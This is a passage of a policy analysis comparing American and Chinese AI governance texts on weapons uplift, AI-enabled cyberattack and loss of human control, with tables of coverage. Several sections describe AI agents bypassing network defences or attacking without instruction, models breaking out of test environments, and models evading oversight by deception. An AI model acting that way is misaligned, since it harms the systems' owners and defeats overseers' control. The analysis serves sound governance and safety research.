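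In May 2026 the CAC itself also issued guidelines on agents, jointly with other authorities, that list "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Developers must get better at discovering, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. In September, days before version 3.0 came out, the regulator flagged loss of control and the risks of combining AI with biology, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. A warning from the CAC carries more weight than one from TC260, because the CAC decides which AI services may launch.

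Other parts of the Chinese state have named fewer risks. In a white paper on arms control, the government warned about AI combined with dual-use chemicals, which have both civilian and military uses. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* points out that the white paper did not address AI's role in other weapons of mass destruction or in cyber misuse. Chinese arms control officials may therefore come to talks with a narrower list of risks than the internet regulator's.

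### How much the catastrophic entries count

Sheehan and Singer expect political content to remain the main concern of China's binding AI rules, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns. The March 2025 standard that Colville describes gives a fair picture of the requirements a Chinese developer must meet before launch, and an entry in a voluntary framework has no comparable force.

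The strongest reply is that TC260's lists tend to become standards. But the standards that Sheehan and Singer describe as finished after version 1.0 concern the labelling of AI-generated content, which fits the state's older priorities. They are good evidence that TC260 can turn an entry into a requirement, but weaker evidence that it will do so for weapons or runaway models. The catastrophic entries have also begun to move toward becoming standards. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) found frontier risks in Chinese plans for technical standards early that year. In February 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark.

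Testing is still a weak point. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, told the state broadcaster CCTV that China urgently needed regular professional tests of models' guardrails, as well as tests for polluted training data and backdoors in open-source components. Without reliable tests, each developer would judge for itself whether its models met a standard on catastrophic risk. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system meant to prevent this, in which companies assess themselves, third parties check the results and regulators carry out spot checks.

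Chinese experts also disagree about urgency. Concordia AI reports that a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that artificial general intelligence, AI able to match people across most intellectual work, could escape control. The think tank ranked this risk as a medium-to-low priority for governance because it thought it unlikely in the near term. This was before the break-outs from test environments in the summer of 2026. In spring 2026, a speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said that AI safety had risen much higher on Beijing's agenda but that the government had not made up its mind. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) found in September that Chinese policymakers largely saw AI as powerful but governable.

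A government with that view will tend to prefer better controls to a halt. TC260 has put AI innovation and development first in all the principles it has written since 2024, alongside its promises on safety. When Anthropic called for slower AI development in September 2026, the state newspaper Global Times attacked the idea as a "Cold War" tactic, The Straits Times reported. Xi's speech suggests that concern about catastrophic risks has reached China's top leadership, but it is weak evidence that Beijing would give up a training run because of them.

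### A domestic roadmap or a diplomatic offer

Sheehan and Singer argue that the audience is mainly domestic, and Geopolitechs adds a bureaucratic motive. The CAC uses the annual updates to keep its influence over AI policy, while a separate international body, which Beijing has promoted as a forum for AI cooperation, represents China and its partners abroad. If so, the CAC might add a new risk to the list partly to show that it is keeping up with the technology.

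Some evidence also suggests a diplomatic purpose. Every version has an official English text, which in version 3.0 takes up more pages than the Chinese. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025) presented version 2.0 in a state newspaper as a response to global risks and opportunities. Hong told China Daily that China was using the same version to align further with international norms. When version 1.0 came out, SESEC called it a neutral tool well suited for other countries to adopt, but also expected new Chinese standards to follow it. Li made a similar claim for version 3.0, calling China's approach a practical reference for global AI safety governance.

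If TC260 writes mainly for foreigners, the framework is closer to an offer to Washington, but American officials also have more reason to suspect that it is meant to impress them. More of the document makes sense if it is written for a domestic audience, since foreign diplomats have little use for pages of instructions on data labelling and software components. But Chinese developers could not carry out the call for consensus rules on catastrophic risks alone, and TC260 published it less than two weeks before Xi's visit to Washington. American negotiators could more reasonably treat this call as an invitation than any other part of the framework.

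### Categories by Chinese document

The table shows where the main Chinese texts cover each catastrophic category. The row for version 3.0 covers the preface, the principles and the list of risks up to the group on cyberattack.

| Document | Weapons of mass destruction | Cyberattack | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative (2023) | No; misuse by terrorists in general | No | Partly: a general call for human control |
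| Framework 1.0 (2024) | Yes, in an entry on dual-use technology | Yes, in two entries | Yes, as a future ethical risk |
| Framework 2.0 (2025) | Yes, including the knowledge inside models | Yes | Yes, with a principle of its own |
| Framework 3.0 (2026) | Only through general wording on catastrophic risks and malicious use | Yes, in the preface and a group of its own | Yes, in the preface, a principle and the inherent and secondary risks |

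## Help with weapons of mass destruction

In September 2024, TC260 described the danger of AI-assisted weapons in almost the same words Biden had used less than a year earlier. Both governments have since changed their wording. They still fear that AI could help people build such weapons, but their texts differ on which weapons they cover, who might misuse a model and how the model would help.

### The 2023 order and Framework 1.0 side by side

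Biden's first example of a dangerous task was making it much easier for non-experts to obtain CBRN weapons. TC260's corresponding passage is in its entry on dual-use items and technologies, in the official English text that SESEC reproduced. The table compares the two passages phrase by phrase.

| Element | Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | Framework 1.0 (September 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| What is at risk | "security, national economic security, national public health or safety" | "national security, economic security, and public health security" |
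| What AI does | "substantially lowering the barrier of entry" | "greatly reducing the capability requirements" |
| Whom it helps | "non-experts" | "non-experts" |
| What they could do | "design, synthesize, acquire, or use" | "design, synthesize, acquire, and use" |
| Which weapons | "chemical, biological, radiological, or nuclear" | "nuclear, biological, and chemical weapons and missiles" |
| Next danger | "automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation" | "automatic vulnerability discovering and exploiting" |

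The two passages use the same four verbs in the same order, which is probably not a coincidence. "Synthesize" suits a chemical or a virus much better than a missile, which suggests that the Chinese drafters copied the verbs and then changed the list of weapons. Even if a translator borrowed American phrases for the English version, that would not explain why both passages move straight from weapons to automated hacking. TC260 covered Biden's third example, evasion of human control, in a separate entry and in its own words.

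The drafters very probably consulted the American order or a text derived from it. They also thought its description of the danger was good enough to use in guidance to Chinese developers. This gives American diplomats a useful argument, because Chinese officials can hardly dismiss the description as a pretext for holding China back when their own committee adopted it.

The borrowing doesn't prove that TC260 had evidence of its own, would accept American test results or would stop a training run because of them. A committee can easily copy a sentence into voluntary guidance. The shared wording also didn't last long. Trump revoked the order four months after TC260 published version 1.0, and TC260 rewrote its own entry the following year.

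### How both sides changed the wording

In July 2024, NIST's AI 600-1 defined the risk more broadly than Biden's order had, as "eased access to or synthesis of materially nefarious information or design capabilities" related to CBRN weapons or other dangerous materials. The order required a substantial drop in the barrier for non-experts, but NIST set no minimum amount of help. The White House's 2025 Action Plan referred only to new national security risks in the development of CBRNE weapons, without mentioning non-experts or how much a model would have to help them.

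TC260 became more specific in version 2.0. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing, quotes the new entry in Chinese and English. The entry starts with the huge collections of text that models are trained on, some of which contain basic theory relevant to nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. Developers can add retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents and gives them to the model before it answers. TC260 feared that extremists and terrorists could use this combination to learn how to design, make and use such weapons, and that existing controls would then fail.

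The Chinese title of this entry describes weapons knowledge and capabilities as 失控, "out of control". TC260 uses the same word for an AI system that escapes its operators. Tsinghua CISS includes both meanings in one definition, although testing whether a chatbot would help a terrorist is quite different from testing whether it would disobey everyone. Negotiators who agreed to prevent "loss of control" could therefore have different dangers in mind.

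In version 3.0, TC260 does not name these weapons in its preface, its principles or its risk groups on models, data, agents, robots and cyberattack. This is not good evidence that the committee has dropped the category, since the weapons entry also came after cyberattack in version 1.0. The new entry on data handling describes a related problem, in which knowledge from the training data stays hidden in a model's parameters and users may be able to extract it, but the entry concerns leaks of data and personal information.

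### Which weapons count

Both countries list nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. China's main addition is missiles, which can deliver any of the three but can also carry ordinary explosives. In its countermeasures for version 1.0, TC260 gave missiles as an example of weapons of mass destruction. A trigger that included missiles could also flag routine work, such as helping a satellite company's engineers guide a rocket. The other categories mostly avoid this problem.

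American texts name radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. TC260 might consider these part of the nuclear category, but it does not say so. The Action Plan also adds explosives, which widens the category much further. Explosives are far easier to make than nuclear or biological weapons, and a single bomb would rarely cause damage on a national scale. If help with any bomb counted, officials could be asked to halt training over a danger well below catastrophe.

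Chinese bodies don't all use TC260's list. Concordia AI describes a November 2025 report by an expert committee of the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises. The committee called for countries to jointly restrict AI use in sensitive areas related to CBRN weapons and missiles, wording that combines the two lists. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the work, so the report shows what an international group of experts could agree on rather than what Beijing has accepted.

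The Chinese government's arms control white paper of the same month linked AI only to dual-use chemicals. Concordia AI suggests this may be because officials wanted to publicise a workshop on AI and chemical safety that China had recently hosted with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Chinese government bodies have referred to biological and nuclear risks from AI elsewhere.

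### Whose misuse

Biden's order and Framework 1.0 described the dangerous user as a non-expert, while TC260's version 2.0 described them as an extremist or terrorist. The 2.0 wording covers a trained biologist who joined a terrorist group, whom the earlier wording left out, but it no longer covers a curious student with no bad intentions.

The difference matters for testing. Terrorists vary in skill, money and equipment, so researchers cannot measure how a model will affect terrorists in general. They can measure how much a model helps volunteers without laboratory training with a harmless substitute task. Even a government worried mainly about terrorism would therefore probably have to test how much a model helps people of a stated skill level.

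None of these entries is about a government using AI in its own weapons programme. An article in TIME argues that AI companies also focus on the scenario of a lone terrorist with a pandemic virus, and have paid too little attention to states and organised groups. Leaving out states makes it easier for two nuclear-armed powers to agree, because the United States and China can both oppose terrorists with nerve gas without discussing their own arsenals. In May 2026 they reached an understanding on non-state actors.

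The term "non-state actor" needs a definition because it can cover more than terrorists and armed groups. In *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (Lu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a CISS essay collection on the misuse of AI by non-state actors, the military law scholar Li Qiang also includes companies, universities and non-governmental organisations. Most AI developers are non-state actors under that definition.

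### What a model contributes

TC260's 2025 entry describes dangerous information that a model either learned in training or retrieves later. Biden's wording covered any way a model lowered the barrier to weapons of mass destruction, including by correcting a beginner's mistakes without revealing anything secret.

Xiao Qian, a deputy director of CISS, comes closer to the American view in her essay for Lu and colleagues. She argues that the main risk is a model's ability to combine and explain scattered public information, more than its exposure to sensitive raw data. If she is right, removing weapons documents from the training data will help less than TC260's account implies. A capable model could still use ordinary chemistry and biology to work out part of what was removed, and developers can't remove those subjects without ruining the model for science.

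There are good reasons to doubt that an AI model's explanations are enough to let someone build such a weapon. NIST pointed out in AI 600-1 that anyone making a chemical or biological weapon would still need expertise, materials and facilities. In another of the CISS essays, Qi Haotian of Peking University argues that AI-assisted biological design becomes highly dangerous only when combined with weak laboratory oversight, obtainable materials and practical know-how shared online. On this view, the same model could be a modest danger in one country and a serious one in another, which would make it hard to set a threshold based on the model alone.

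### Evidence of uplift

Uplift is the extra ability that a model gives someone. The obvious way to measure it is to have two groups attempt the same task, one with a model and the internet and the other with only the internet. The difference between their results is the uplift. Without the second group, researchers may credit the model with help that participants could have got from a search engine.

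In 2024 NIST judged the uplift to be small, citing research in which language models helped little more than ordinary web searches with planning a biological attack. Companies became less confident of this in 2025. According to Lu and colleagues, the International AI Safety Report of February 2026 found that several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025, after pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would significantly help novices develop biological weapons. *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reports similar restrictions based on the risk of chemical as well as biological weapons.

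This is a real change, but "could not rule out" is weaker evidence than a measured effect. Given the same inconclusive results, a cautious company would add safeguards, while a less cautious one might release the model without them. If the two governments used this phrase in a halt trigger, they would have to decide how much testing a developer must do before its failure to rule out the danger counts.

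Xiao describes a more specific test, published in December 2025 by Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey of the American research organisation RAND. They held systematic conversations with three models from 2024: Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models gave fairly accurate technical guidance on recreating a live virus. The test measured the quality of the models' explanations, so it does not show how many novices would succeed in a laboratory. But it undermines the claim that such models only repeat vague textbook material, and all three were old by late 2026.

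She also discusses tests that OpenAI ran with outside experts on GPT-4 in 2023. Without safeguards, the model helped non-specialists understand complex chemical processes faster than conventional searching did. It could help them reason about a plan but could not carry out the chemistry or check the result. The tests are too old to establish what current models can do, but they are still useful because they separate planning from laboratory work, which later evaluators also need to do.

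Both of these tests are American, although Xiao is writing for a Chinese institute. The Chinese evaluations that Concordia AI describes focus on other matters. In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology published a 58-page report on AI safety that included results for 15 open-source coding models but did not discuss CBRN risks. This surprised Concordia AI, because the academy's president, Yu Xiaohui, had publicly stressed the importance of those risks. The academy observed that foreign evaluations tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus more on compliance with domestic laws and values.

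Chinese experts already cite American results when they argue that the danger is real, which suggests the two countries could agree on evidence. Chinese officials would find it harder to accept those results as the reason for stopping a Chinese company's training run. They would probably want to repeat the tests themselves, and testers on both sides would then have to share methods that could help an attacker if they leaked.

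One test would not be enough. Making a pandemic virus involves different steps from making explosives, chemical weapons or biological agents that do not spread from person to person, according to TIME. A model could therefore pass a virology test and still give dangerous help with chemistry.

### The CISS study and differences in perception

The CISS collection grew out of talks in Munich in February 2026 with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Swiss mediation group. Academics rather than officials wrote it, but CISS does research for Chinese ministries, including the Foreign Ministry.

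Xiao finds broad international agreement that AI-assisted disinformation and cyberattacks are near-term risks, and that CBRN misuse is less likely but would have extreme consequences. The disagreement is over whether to judge a risk by the intentions of the people involved or by its effects on the wider system. She connects this disagreement with a recent move from "AI safety" to "AI security". Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the Trump administration strengthened CAISI's role. Xiao thinks such changes have weakened the momentum for cooperation, because governments find it harder to work with a rival on a subject once they treat it as a national security issue.

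She describes this as a division within the international community, without assigning one position to Washington and the other to Beijing. The official texts don't divide neatly either. TC260 named users by their intentions in version 2.0, while Biden's order described how a model affected what people could do.

Another essay in Lu and colleagues bears more directly on a halt. Zheng Lefeng, a doctoral researcher at CISS, compares AI with nuclear weapons. Governments kept nuclear weapons from terrorists largely by guarding scarce materials and making each state responsible for the people and companies on its territory. AI models have no equivalent of uranium, because people can copy them easily. Zheng nevertheless thinks the two countries have three advantages in this area: they face the same threat, the subject is fairly technical, and they would be limiting only the most dangerous uses,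 not each other's ability to develop AI.

A halt trigger would remove that last advantage because it would stop development on both sides. Zheng already sees strategic competition, low political trust and disputes over trade and technology as obstacles to cooperation. Qi would rather strengthen institutions and safeguards than broadly restrict the spread of AI capabilities. He suggests that the two countries start by introducing basic guardrails on models' chemical and biological output at the same time, and by discussing emergency scenarios through unofficial channels. Chinese scholars can therefore regard terrorist use of AI as a grave shared danger without supporting a halt to a training run.

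### What each side proposes to do

The Chinese measures begin with training data. In version 1.0, TC260 told developers to exclude sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. An inspector could in theory check for such material before a training run, but would need access to the training data, which is one of a company's most valuable secrets. The inspector would also need an agreed list of forbidden documents, and even exchanging that list would be dangerous.

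TC260 also wants providers to control end use, meaning what customers do with a system. In 2024 it told them to remove features open to abuse and to get better at tracing whether anyone was using their systems to make weapons. In version 2.0 it called for specific requirements on the use of AI in nuclear, biological, chemical and missile work. A company that runs its model on its own servers can watch for suspicious requests and close accounts, but it usually can't see what people do with a model they have downloaded.

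American policy relies more on CAISI's testing. The other main American safeguard is screening orders for synthetic DNA, which Biden's order promoted and Trump kept in the Action Plan. A supplier compares the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and checks who the customer is. The White House also proposed that suppliers share information about suspicious customers, so that someone refused by one company could not simply try another.

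These measures cover different stages and could work together. Data exclusion limits what a model learns, testing reveals what it can do, end-use control restricts its customers, and DNA screening may stop a person who has already received the model's help. Only testing produces a result that could trigger a halt. Xiao's recommendations are closer to American practice here than TC260's data rules. She wants developers to test open-weight models with biosecurity experts before release and to restrict the release of any model with proven CBRN-related capabilities.

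The two countries might also agree on verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. Xiao Xi, a dean at Jilin University whose work Concordia AI summarises, notes that the convention has no legally binding way to do this. She calls for more cooperation through the United Nations. Trump and a senior State Department official have separately supported using AI to verify the convention. Better tools might help inspectors find a secret weapons programme, but they would not help them detect when a model in training had become dangerous.

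### Three hard cases

Biden's order would not have covered a model just for explaining textbook virology, such as how viruses enter cells and why some spread more easily than others. A student can learn the same material in a library, so the model does not lower the barrier to a weapon. California's SB 53 explicitly exempts information already publicly available elsewhere in substantially similar form. TC260's 2025 entry is much broader, since it begins with basic theoretical knowledge in training data. Read literally, it would cover almost every general-purpose model, which makes it too broad to serve as a trigger, though it could still describe a concern.

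**Biological design tools** are specialised models that scientists use to propose new proteins or genetic sequences, often for medicines. Many of them process biological data instead of conversation, and their main users are experts. In AI 600-1, NIST warned that these tools might extend design abilities beyond what text-based models could offer.

Biden's definition of a dual-use foundation model fit specialized biological models poorly because it covered only large models with broad training data. His reporting rules partly closed this gap. The general reporting threshold was 10²⁶ computing operations in training, but it was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Version 1.0 of TC260's framework includes the design of biological weapons, but only by non-experts. Version 2.0 describes a system that learns from wide-ranging text and looks up documents, which is closer to a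 chatbot than to a specialized biological model.

A halt limited to frontier models could therefore miss the AI system that contributed most to a biological weapon. DNA screening might still catch the resulting sequence if the supplier could recognise it as dangerous without a similar sequence in its own records.

Biden's order covered open-weight models stripped of their safeguards through its clause on models that people could easily modify. The Action Plan encourages open-weight models but provides no way to recover one after release. TC260's Framework 3.0 covers models without safeguards too. It also sets red lines for downloading and using open-source models, according to a CCTV interviewer in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), but a terrorist would ignore them.

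| Document | Textbook virology | Biological design tool | Open-weight model without safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | No | Partly: reporting rules, but not the main definition | Yes |
| NIST AI 600-1 | Partly: no minimum level of help | Yes | Only in general terms |
| AI Action Plan | No | Partly: through DNA screening | Partly: testing of frontier models |
| Framework 1.0 | No | Partly: design by non-experts | Partly: flaws passed on to later models |
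| Framework 2.0 | Yes, if read literally | Poor fit | Yes |
| Framework 3.0, entries on models and data | No | No | Yes, for misuse in general |

American and Chinese official documents are closest to each other on open-weight models. Developers would have to finish testing these models before releasing them, because downloaded copies cannot be recalled.

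## AI-enabled cyberattack

Of the catastrophic risks, cyberattack appears most consistently in both countries' documents, and both governments gave it more prominence in 2026. They are much less clear about who they expect to carry out the attacks.

### Criminals, rival states and AI acting alone

If an AI system broke into the network that controls a city's water pumps and stopped them, a criminal gang could have sent it to extort a ransom, or a foreign military to practise for a war. The system could also be the water company's own AI agent, which had been told to speed up the billing software and bypassed the network's defences to do so. Engineers might at first find much the same traces in their logs in all three cases, but police would deal with a gang, diplomats and soldiers with a foreign military, and the developer with its agent.

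Official texts often don't distinguish between these cases. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) refers to "powerful offensive cyber operations" that a model makes possible by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws in a wide range of targets. It does not specify who would carry them out. This is reasonable in a definition of a dangerous model, because a thief or an army could use the same capability.

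To address attackers from abroad, Biden's order also directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models with potential uses in hacking. Until the department decided which models qualified, the definition covered those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the order's general threshold, on a cluster above a set speed. The rules would have applied to all foreign customers, without distinguishing criminals from front companies for intelligence services. Inspectors verifying a halt to AI training would want much the same information about who was training which models.

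The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) focuses more clearly on rival states. It expects AI to become more useful for both attack and defence, and proposes a centre for sharing warnings among operators of critical infrastructure. It also describes the risks in American frontier models as a likely preview of what foreign adversaries will soon possess. By this reasoning, an official could treat an alarming test result as a reason to move faster, since a rival will soon have the same ability.

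Trump's *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) refers to "external threats" and to theft by "adversaries" without naming a country, and the only attackers it describes in any detail are criminals. It also seeks to have AI, including covered frontier models where appropriate, help defenders such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The Congressional Research Service adds that the order has agencies assess how advanced models might serve offensive as well as defensive cyber operations. The same agencies may therefore see a model that is good at hacking as both a danger and a possible tool.

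Version 1.0 of TC260's framework had one entry on everyday hacking, such as cracking passwords and sending phishing emails, and another on "cyber weapons" that closely followed Biden's definition. The committee did not name a military user, though "weapons" suggests one. In the English text that SESEC reproduced, the two measures listed under cyberspace risks concern tampering with models and leaks of sensitive data, and neither deals with people using AI to hack.

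The cyberattack group in version 3.0 has three entries, in which TC260 comes closer to distinguishing between types of attackers. The entry on the spread of attack skills covers anyone who can give a model instructions in plain language, including people who build autonomous cyber weapons and pass them on. In the entry on weak defences, TC260 warns that security tools relying on fixed rules and samples of known malicious code may fail against attacks that adapt. TC260 adds that uneven AI development is upsetting the balance of security capabilities in cyberspace, a phrase that fits rival powers better than thieves, although TC260 doesn't specify whose capabilities it means.

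The remaining entry is about agents that attack without instruction. In severe cases, these attacks could cause widespread incidents with no warning. TC260 explains in a boxed note that this might happen when a company lets an agent use networks, run programs and change files. If the agent's restraints, isolation and monitoring are inadequate, its faulty reasoning can lead directly to real actions.

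| Document | Criminals and other non-state attackers | The other state | AI acting without instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked) | Yes, among foreign attackers | Partly: foreign attackers of any kind | No |
| AI Action Plan (2025) | Only in general terms | Yes, as "foreign adversaries" | No |
| Executive Order 14409 (2026) | Yes | Partly: unnamed "adversaries" | No |
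| White House Accord (2026, voluntary) | Only in general terms | No | Yes |
| Framework 1.0 (2024) | Only in general terms | Partly: "cyber weapons" with no named user | No |
| Framework 3.0 (2026) | Yes, as attackers in general | Partly: the balance of capabilities | Yes |

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company decided not to release it to the public. According to ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, the model found and fixed a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a program for handling audio and video. Anthropic gave a limited version to companies including Apple, Google and Microsoft for defensive work through Project Glasswing.

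Some of these skills came with general improvements to the model, without Anthropic deliberately training for them. A developer could therefore reach a cyber threshold while trying to build a better coding or research assistant, and a halt over hacking ability would also stop work on a model that people wanted for other reasons.

Few Chinese observers openly disputed Anthropic's account. One security researcher, speaking anonymously to a Chinese technology outlet, thought Mythos mattered more for making it easier to become a hacker than for giving hackers a stronger tool. China-based analysts at the consulting firm IDC were more worried about Glasswing. Chinese banks, hospitals, energy companies and government offices rely on open-source software in which Mythos had found serious flaws. Glasswing's members could learn of such flaws early and fix them, while Chinese defenders would have to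 find them on their own and would stay exposed for longer.

In IDC's view, the main American safeguard, restricted access, makes China less safe. This is partly because attackers can exploit a flaw in open-source software before the fix is public and Chinese users can install it. American officials who say restricted access makes everyone safer should expect Chinese officials to ask why no Chinese hospital or bank is on the access list.

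A Chinese think tank representative asked Anthropic for access to Mythos, and Anthropic refused on the spot, according to a New York Times account summarised in The European Conservative's *Anthropic Rejects Chinese Access to Restricted “Mythos” AI Model*. Before the September summit, Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials saw Mythos as a potential offensive weapon and resented being denied it even for ordinary use. The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*, which relays that report, notes that Beijing was promoting open AI abroad at the same time.

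China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, publicly raised this concern in the CAC's journal in September. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. He did not allege that anyone had used either model against China. He wrote that "some countries and organizations" could now find large numbers of flaws and complete complex attacks automatically, which put China's critical infrastructure at serious risk. The first of his six warnings, however, was about political rumours and harmful information.

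TC260 published Framework 3.0 the next day. Its numbered entries on cyberattack name no American model, but their points about cheap attacks, failing defences and an upset balance between attack and defence are close to those of Chen and the IDC analysts. Mythos very probably helped move cyberattack up the Chinese list, though TC260 already had two entries on the subject in 2024. The summer's reports of models breaking out of tests are another likely cause of the rise.

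The American evidence is also circumstantial. Trump signed his order eight weeks after Anthropic's announcement. CIO Dive presents part of the order as a response to a "tidal wave" of AI-generated reports of software flaws. The order's plan to give selected "trusted partners" early access to covered frontier models closely resembles Glasswing.

So far the alarm has been more about AI's capabilities than about damage. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States and four other English-speaking countries, warned that frontier models could reshape cyber operations within months. Martin notes that by mid-September, reports of software flaws had reached record levels, but nobody had yet observed a matching rise in attacks. A halt trigger based on a surge in damage would not have been met by then, even though both governments were already worried enough to change their documents.

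### The London statement

Ten days after the Mythos announcement, scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere met at the Royal Society in London for the fifth meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in 2023. They included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University. The participants signed a joint statement, which Tsinghua AIR published in Chinese and English in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). It is a statement by experts, not an official document of either government.

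The signatories predicted that non-state actors "with minimal capacity" would gain some state-level cyberattack methods within a year. They reasoned that frontier systems could already do in hours coding work that took expert teams weeks, and could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. Far more people would be able to attempt attacks that shut down hospitals, water supplies or power grids, which had once required the resources of a state.

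Two cases from September fit the first part of this prediction. Anthropic reported that a Chinese-speaking group had used Claude to find several previously unknown flaws in a major security product, and it identified two of the operators as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. A few Californian programmers said they had used AI to help make a worm, a program that spreads by itself, that could compromise millions of accounts on the Chinese app WeChat, according to Gulf News' *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026). Both groups were small and neither was a government. But the cases don't settle whether amateurs can now do what states do, because besides finding flaws, an attack on a power grid takes knowledge of the equipment and a way to stay hidden.

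The scientists asked governments and developers to agree on levels of hacking ability that would trigger testing before release and, where warranted, a delay. They wanted a legal compact rather than voluntary promises alone, which goes further than Trump's June order. They also wanted leading AI countries, with the United States and China named first, to build their own capacity to run such tests. The proposal has most of the elements of a halt trigger, but it would delay a model's release instead of halting its development. A delay gives defenders time to fix flaws, but in the meantime the developer could keep training the model and a government with early access could use it.

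The two language versions differ in ways that would cause trouble in a treaty, even though the document is only a few pages long and its writers agreed with one another. The English version defines non-state actors as individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities with the intent and capacity to misuse AI, while the Chinese version defines them as actors without government authorisation (未经政府授权). A private company that hacks under a secret government contract would therefore count as a non-state actor under the English wording but not under the Chinese. The stakes in the closing appeal also differ, from "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" in English to hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives in the official Chinese translation.

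### Silence and accusation about states

Trump's order and Chen's article both describe AI-assisted attackers as a threat to critical infrastructure, and both governments want to keep criminals from using AI to hack. But each government is concerned with its own hospitals and power stations, and neither promises in these texts not to attack the other's.

The US and China mostly accuse each other when discussing cyberattacks by states. In the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on cases of cyberattacks* (2025), spokesperson Guo Jiakun endorsed a Chinese report of two US government attacks routed through other countries. The same report counted more than 600 attacks by foreign state-level groups on important Chinese agencies in 2024. Four weeks later, in the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the US Ganging up with Allies* (2025),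 Guo responded to an international advisory that accused Chinese state-sponsored hackers of targeting networks worldwide since at least 2021. He called such charges politically motivated disinformation.

That October, China's Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of hacking the centre that sets the country's standard time, which its power, finance and defence systems depend on. The ministry said it had evidence but included none in its post (Fortune, 2025). The US embassy did not address the allegation and instead criticised China's own attacks. Beijing routinely denies running offensive operations, although Western researchers attribute many to it. Martin also describes leaked documents that appear to show a Chinese state-backed platform for rehearsing attacks on neighbouring countries' critical infrastructure.

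Given this history, an actual attack would be a poor trigger for a halt. The two governments would first have to agree on who was behind it, and each would have a motive to blame the other or deny its own part. A test of a model's hacking ability avoids that dispute because the result is the same whoever later uses the model. However, the existing American test belongs to the NSA, the agency that Beijing accuses of attacking China's timekeeping systems. Chinese officials would have little reason to trust the NSA's scores or let the agency examine a Chinese model.

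A government may itself want the ability it is trying to keep from criminals, since a model that can break into well-defended networks is useful to an intelligence service. Restricted access, as in Glasswing or the June order, keeps such a model from criminals but leaves it available to trusted users, including the state. A halt to training would deny it to everyone. The two governments' statements about criminals therefore support access controls more strongly than they support a halt.

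There is also some pressure to cooperate. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua CISS told AFP, in the report Gulf News carried, that both powers were developing "a more realistic and shared understanding" of the risks and felt more urgency to work together. He also said China was concerned that "security" might become a tool for restricting its technology, which is an understandable concern after Glasswing.

Attacks that AI agents carry out without anyone ordering them are a better starting point. Neither government gains when an agent doing someone's accounts breaks into a hospital's network, and investigating such an attack doesn't require either side to admit to an operation of its own. TC260 lists this risk in version 3.0. On the US side, it appears only in the voluntary September accord.

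## Loss of human control over AI

An AI agent that breaks into a hospital's network without orders has both carried out a cyberattack and escaped the control of the people running it. American and Chinese officials have described loss of control very differently. In 2023 the Biden White House was concerned about models that could deceive their overseers. A year later TC260 wrote about an AI that might become self-aware and compete with humanity for power. The Chinese description moved closer to the American one in 2026, after models being tested had entered the real computer systems of outside organisations. But the American wording that best matches TC260's newest entry is in an order that Trump has revoked.

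### Deception in the American texts

Biden's order listed "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation" as a dangerous task. This description would cover a model that falsified its activity log but not one that openly ignored an instruction to stop. The order defined models by what they were able to do, so a model could qualify before it had deceived anybody.

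The order does not specify who would do the evading. The usual reading is that the model itself would, and the reporting rules support this, since developers also had to disclose any tests of whether a model could copy itself. But the order's examples on weapons and cyberattack involve people who use a model, and a lawyer could read this one the same way, to cover cases such as a fraudster who might use AI to hide payments from an auditor.

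The main federal texts since January 2025 do not define loss of control. An American negotiator would have to piece together a current definition from the Action Plan's research programme, the June 2026 purchasing rules for national security systems and the six companies' promise about unintended entry into technical systems. Of these, only the promise describes something a model might do wrong.

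California's SB 53 is clearer, and its clause on models that evade their developer or user does not require deception.

### Self-awareness and power in the Chinese texts

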